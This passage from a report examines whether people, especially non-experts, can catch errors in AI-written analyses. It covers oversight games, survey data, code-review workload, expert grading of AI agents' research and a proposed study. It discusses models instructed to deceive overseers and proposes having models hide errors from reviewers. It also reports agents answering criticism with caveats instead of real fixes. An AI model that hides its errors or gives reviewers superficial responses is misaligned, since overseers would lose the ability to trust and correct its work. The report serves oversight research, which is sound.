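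The games leave out much of what matters in a review. All the overseers are models, so the results are not direct evidence about tired, hurried or trusting people. The opponents are instructed to deceive, whereas the errors in an ordinary analysis are usually accidental. A manager also has private knowledge of her business, which a general capability score does not measure. Engels and colleagues note other limits, including that real oversight steps may depend on one another. If every model in the chain has the same blind spot, multiplying the success rates of the steps would overestimate the chance that oversight succeeds.

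The estimates are best read as a warning that a protocol that works when the model is slightly more capable than the reviewer can fail when the gap is large. They are not forecasts of how often managers will catch errors.

### What people say they check

Evidence from everyday use can show whether people review AI work at all, but not how well they review it, because there is no answer key. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, September 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. Respondents could describe in their own words whether, why and how they checked AI output, and 890 gave a relevant answer.

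Of these 890 people, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did, and 24% said they checked rarely or never. These self-reports don't measure how often people caught errors, and some people may have described what they think they ought to do. The novices in the study by Ma and colleagues also rated their own involvement higher than the researchers rated it.

For data analysis, how people check matters more than how many say they do. A quarter of the 890 compared the AI's answer with other sources, often through a search engine. A search can confirm the date of a battle, but no website lists how many products customers returned to a particular shop in November. Another 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that this could lead people to skip checking when errors are hard to spot.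 A silent error gives a plausible result by definition, so these people would often have no reason to check.

Some respondents said they had checked the AI's work at first and stopped as they came to trust it. Stopping may be sensible if the AI has become more accurate, but someone who sees fewer errors can't easily tell whether it is making fewer or making ones that are harder to see.

### When there is more work than reviewers can read

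At work, reviewers may also have too much to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed with AI. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes in.

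The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

Judging by these shares and the growth in volume, people commented on roughly two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

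The company did not undo changes more often, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This is weak evidence about oversight, because somebody has to notice a fault before undoing the change that caused it. A wrong count of returns that nobody notices never appears in this measure. An approval without a comment is also hard to interpret, because the reviewer may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say, or may not have read it.

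The study shows how much review one company did, and its reviewers were professional developers, not managers who can't read code. There are signs of similar pressure elsewhere. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents reported more pull requests needing review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. The fall in human review may be less widespread. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined public code from AI developers and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detected AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor.

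In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers reported using AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. This can save time, but it recreates the problem P15 had with the November returns, where the reviewer's idea of a correct result came from an AI explanation. If one model writes both the code and the explanation, they may contain the same mistake.

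These findings are relevant to whether people will review analyses at work as they do in experiments. An experiment might give a participant 20 minutes to review one analysis, but a manager with 30 waiting may leave some unopened. A display that doubles the catch rate in a laboratory would not help catch errors in those.

### Experts grading work that has no answer key

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested review on much harder work. They gave AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished research papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful computers. The researchers who wrote those two papers then graded what the agents had written as if they were reviewing for a major conference.

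The experts rejected both results, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had completed the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the experts found the experiments poorly chosen and the conclusions unsupported. In one project, the agent tried several ways to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. When these failed, it concluded that no approach of that type would work. A second test on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results.

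This shows that people with deep knowledge of a question could still find serious faults in open-ended work by a frontier model in mid-2026. No non-experts took part, so the study didn't test whether they could do the same. The experts also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but Kirgis and colleagues think the papers were so poor that bias is unlikely to explain the verdicts.

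The experts could judge the work in such detail because they had already spent months on the same questions. That experience is a good substitute for an answer key, but no one has it when a model answers a question that nobody has worked on. This kind of review also takes days of expert time for each paper. Ordinary expert review is less dependable. Kirgis and colleagues cite two trials in which a major AI conference sent the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

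AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the experts. One pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed measures didn't prove that no measure could work. A non-expert could follow that objection, so AI review looks promising. But the AI reviews listed the worst faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats instead of changing the research. A manager who can't rank the objections might do the same.

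The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended accepting either paper. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record, and the experiment doesn't show how often the AI reviewer would reject a good paper. Another AI tool had recommended accepting early drafts, so a manager could have got a different verdict by choosing a different reviewer.

### A study that would close the main gap

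None of the data-analysis studies gave the same analyses to experts, non-experts with an aid and non-experts without one while also varying the strength of the model. Such a study would be large but feasible, and it would directly test whether the catch rate falls as models improve.

Researchers could start with several hundred business questions, including requests for precise counts and open-ended requests for advice. Three models of clearly different strength would analyse all of them. The researchers would look for natural errors by comparing repeated runs and different models, and experts would check every disagreement. The experts would also need to check a random sample of the analyses on which the models agreed, to find mistakes that all the models share. Two experts would solve each selected question without seeing the AI's answer, and a third would look for assumptions that both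 had made. They could take days if necessary, because the answer key has to be reliable even for the strongest model.

From this pool, the researchers would choose 20 wrong and 20 correct analyses from each model, 120 in total. Three groups would review them under the same time limit:

| Group | People | Reviews each | What they see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided non-experts | 90 | 24 | The answer, explanation, code and data |
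| Aided non-experts | 90 | 24 | The same, plus the aid |
| Experts | 30 | 24 | The same as the unaided group |

The aid should present evidence, such as the rows behind each total and small examples where different readings of the question give different answers, without giving a verdict. The researchers would have to build it without knowing where the errors are. Everyone could ask the assistant follow-up questions, as they would at work. A qualifying test on other questions would confirm that the non-experts can't do such analyses alone.

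Each non-expert group would produce 360 reviews of wrong analyses per model. If the reviews were independent, about 175 would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 55%. The extra reviews are included because answers from the same person, or about the same analysis, tend to be similar. At 20 minutes per review, the three groups would need about 1,700 hours in total. This workload is not unrealistic, since Recchia and colleagues' freelancers also worked over several weeks, but the answer key would add a good deal of expert time.

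The researchers would report the catch rate and false alarm rate for each group and model. They would also compare the reviewers' verdicts with simply accepting every analysis, assuming each model's natural error rate. Half of the analyses in the study would be wrong, far more than in ordinary use, so a smaller group should review a set in which only one in ten or twenty is wrong, to show how much less carefully people check when errors are rare.

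The comparison between models would be the most informative part of the study. If experts and non-experts both catch fewer of the strongest model's errors, those errors are harder for everyone to see in the time allowed. If only the non-experts catch fewer, the gap in skill is the likely cause. A stronger model tends to fail on harder questions, so the study should include some questions that all three models got wrong. Otherwise it couldn't separate the effect of harder questions from the effect of more persuasive answers.

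Before anyone reviews the strongest model's work, the researchers should use the results for the two weaker models to predict its catch rate and publish the prediction. This would test the same inference a company has to make about future models. If the prediction turned out to be far off, that would be a strong reason not to extrapolate further. An accurate prediction would be encouraging, but it could not rule out a sudden drop in the catch rate for even stronger models, since results from three models can't show where the trend will change.

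The study would also not test deliberate deception, because natural errors are mostly accidental. Researchers could add a second round, with the same questions and aid, in which they instruct each model to hide an error from the reviewer. If the aid worked equally well in both rounds, that would be much better evidence for relying on it than a high catch rate on accidental errors alone.
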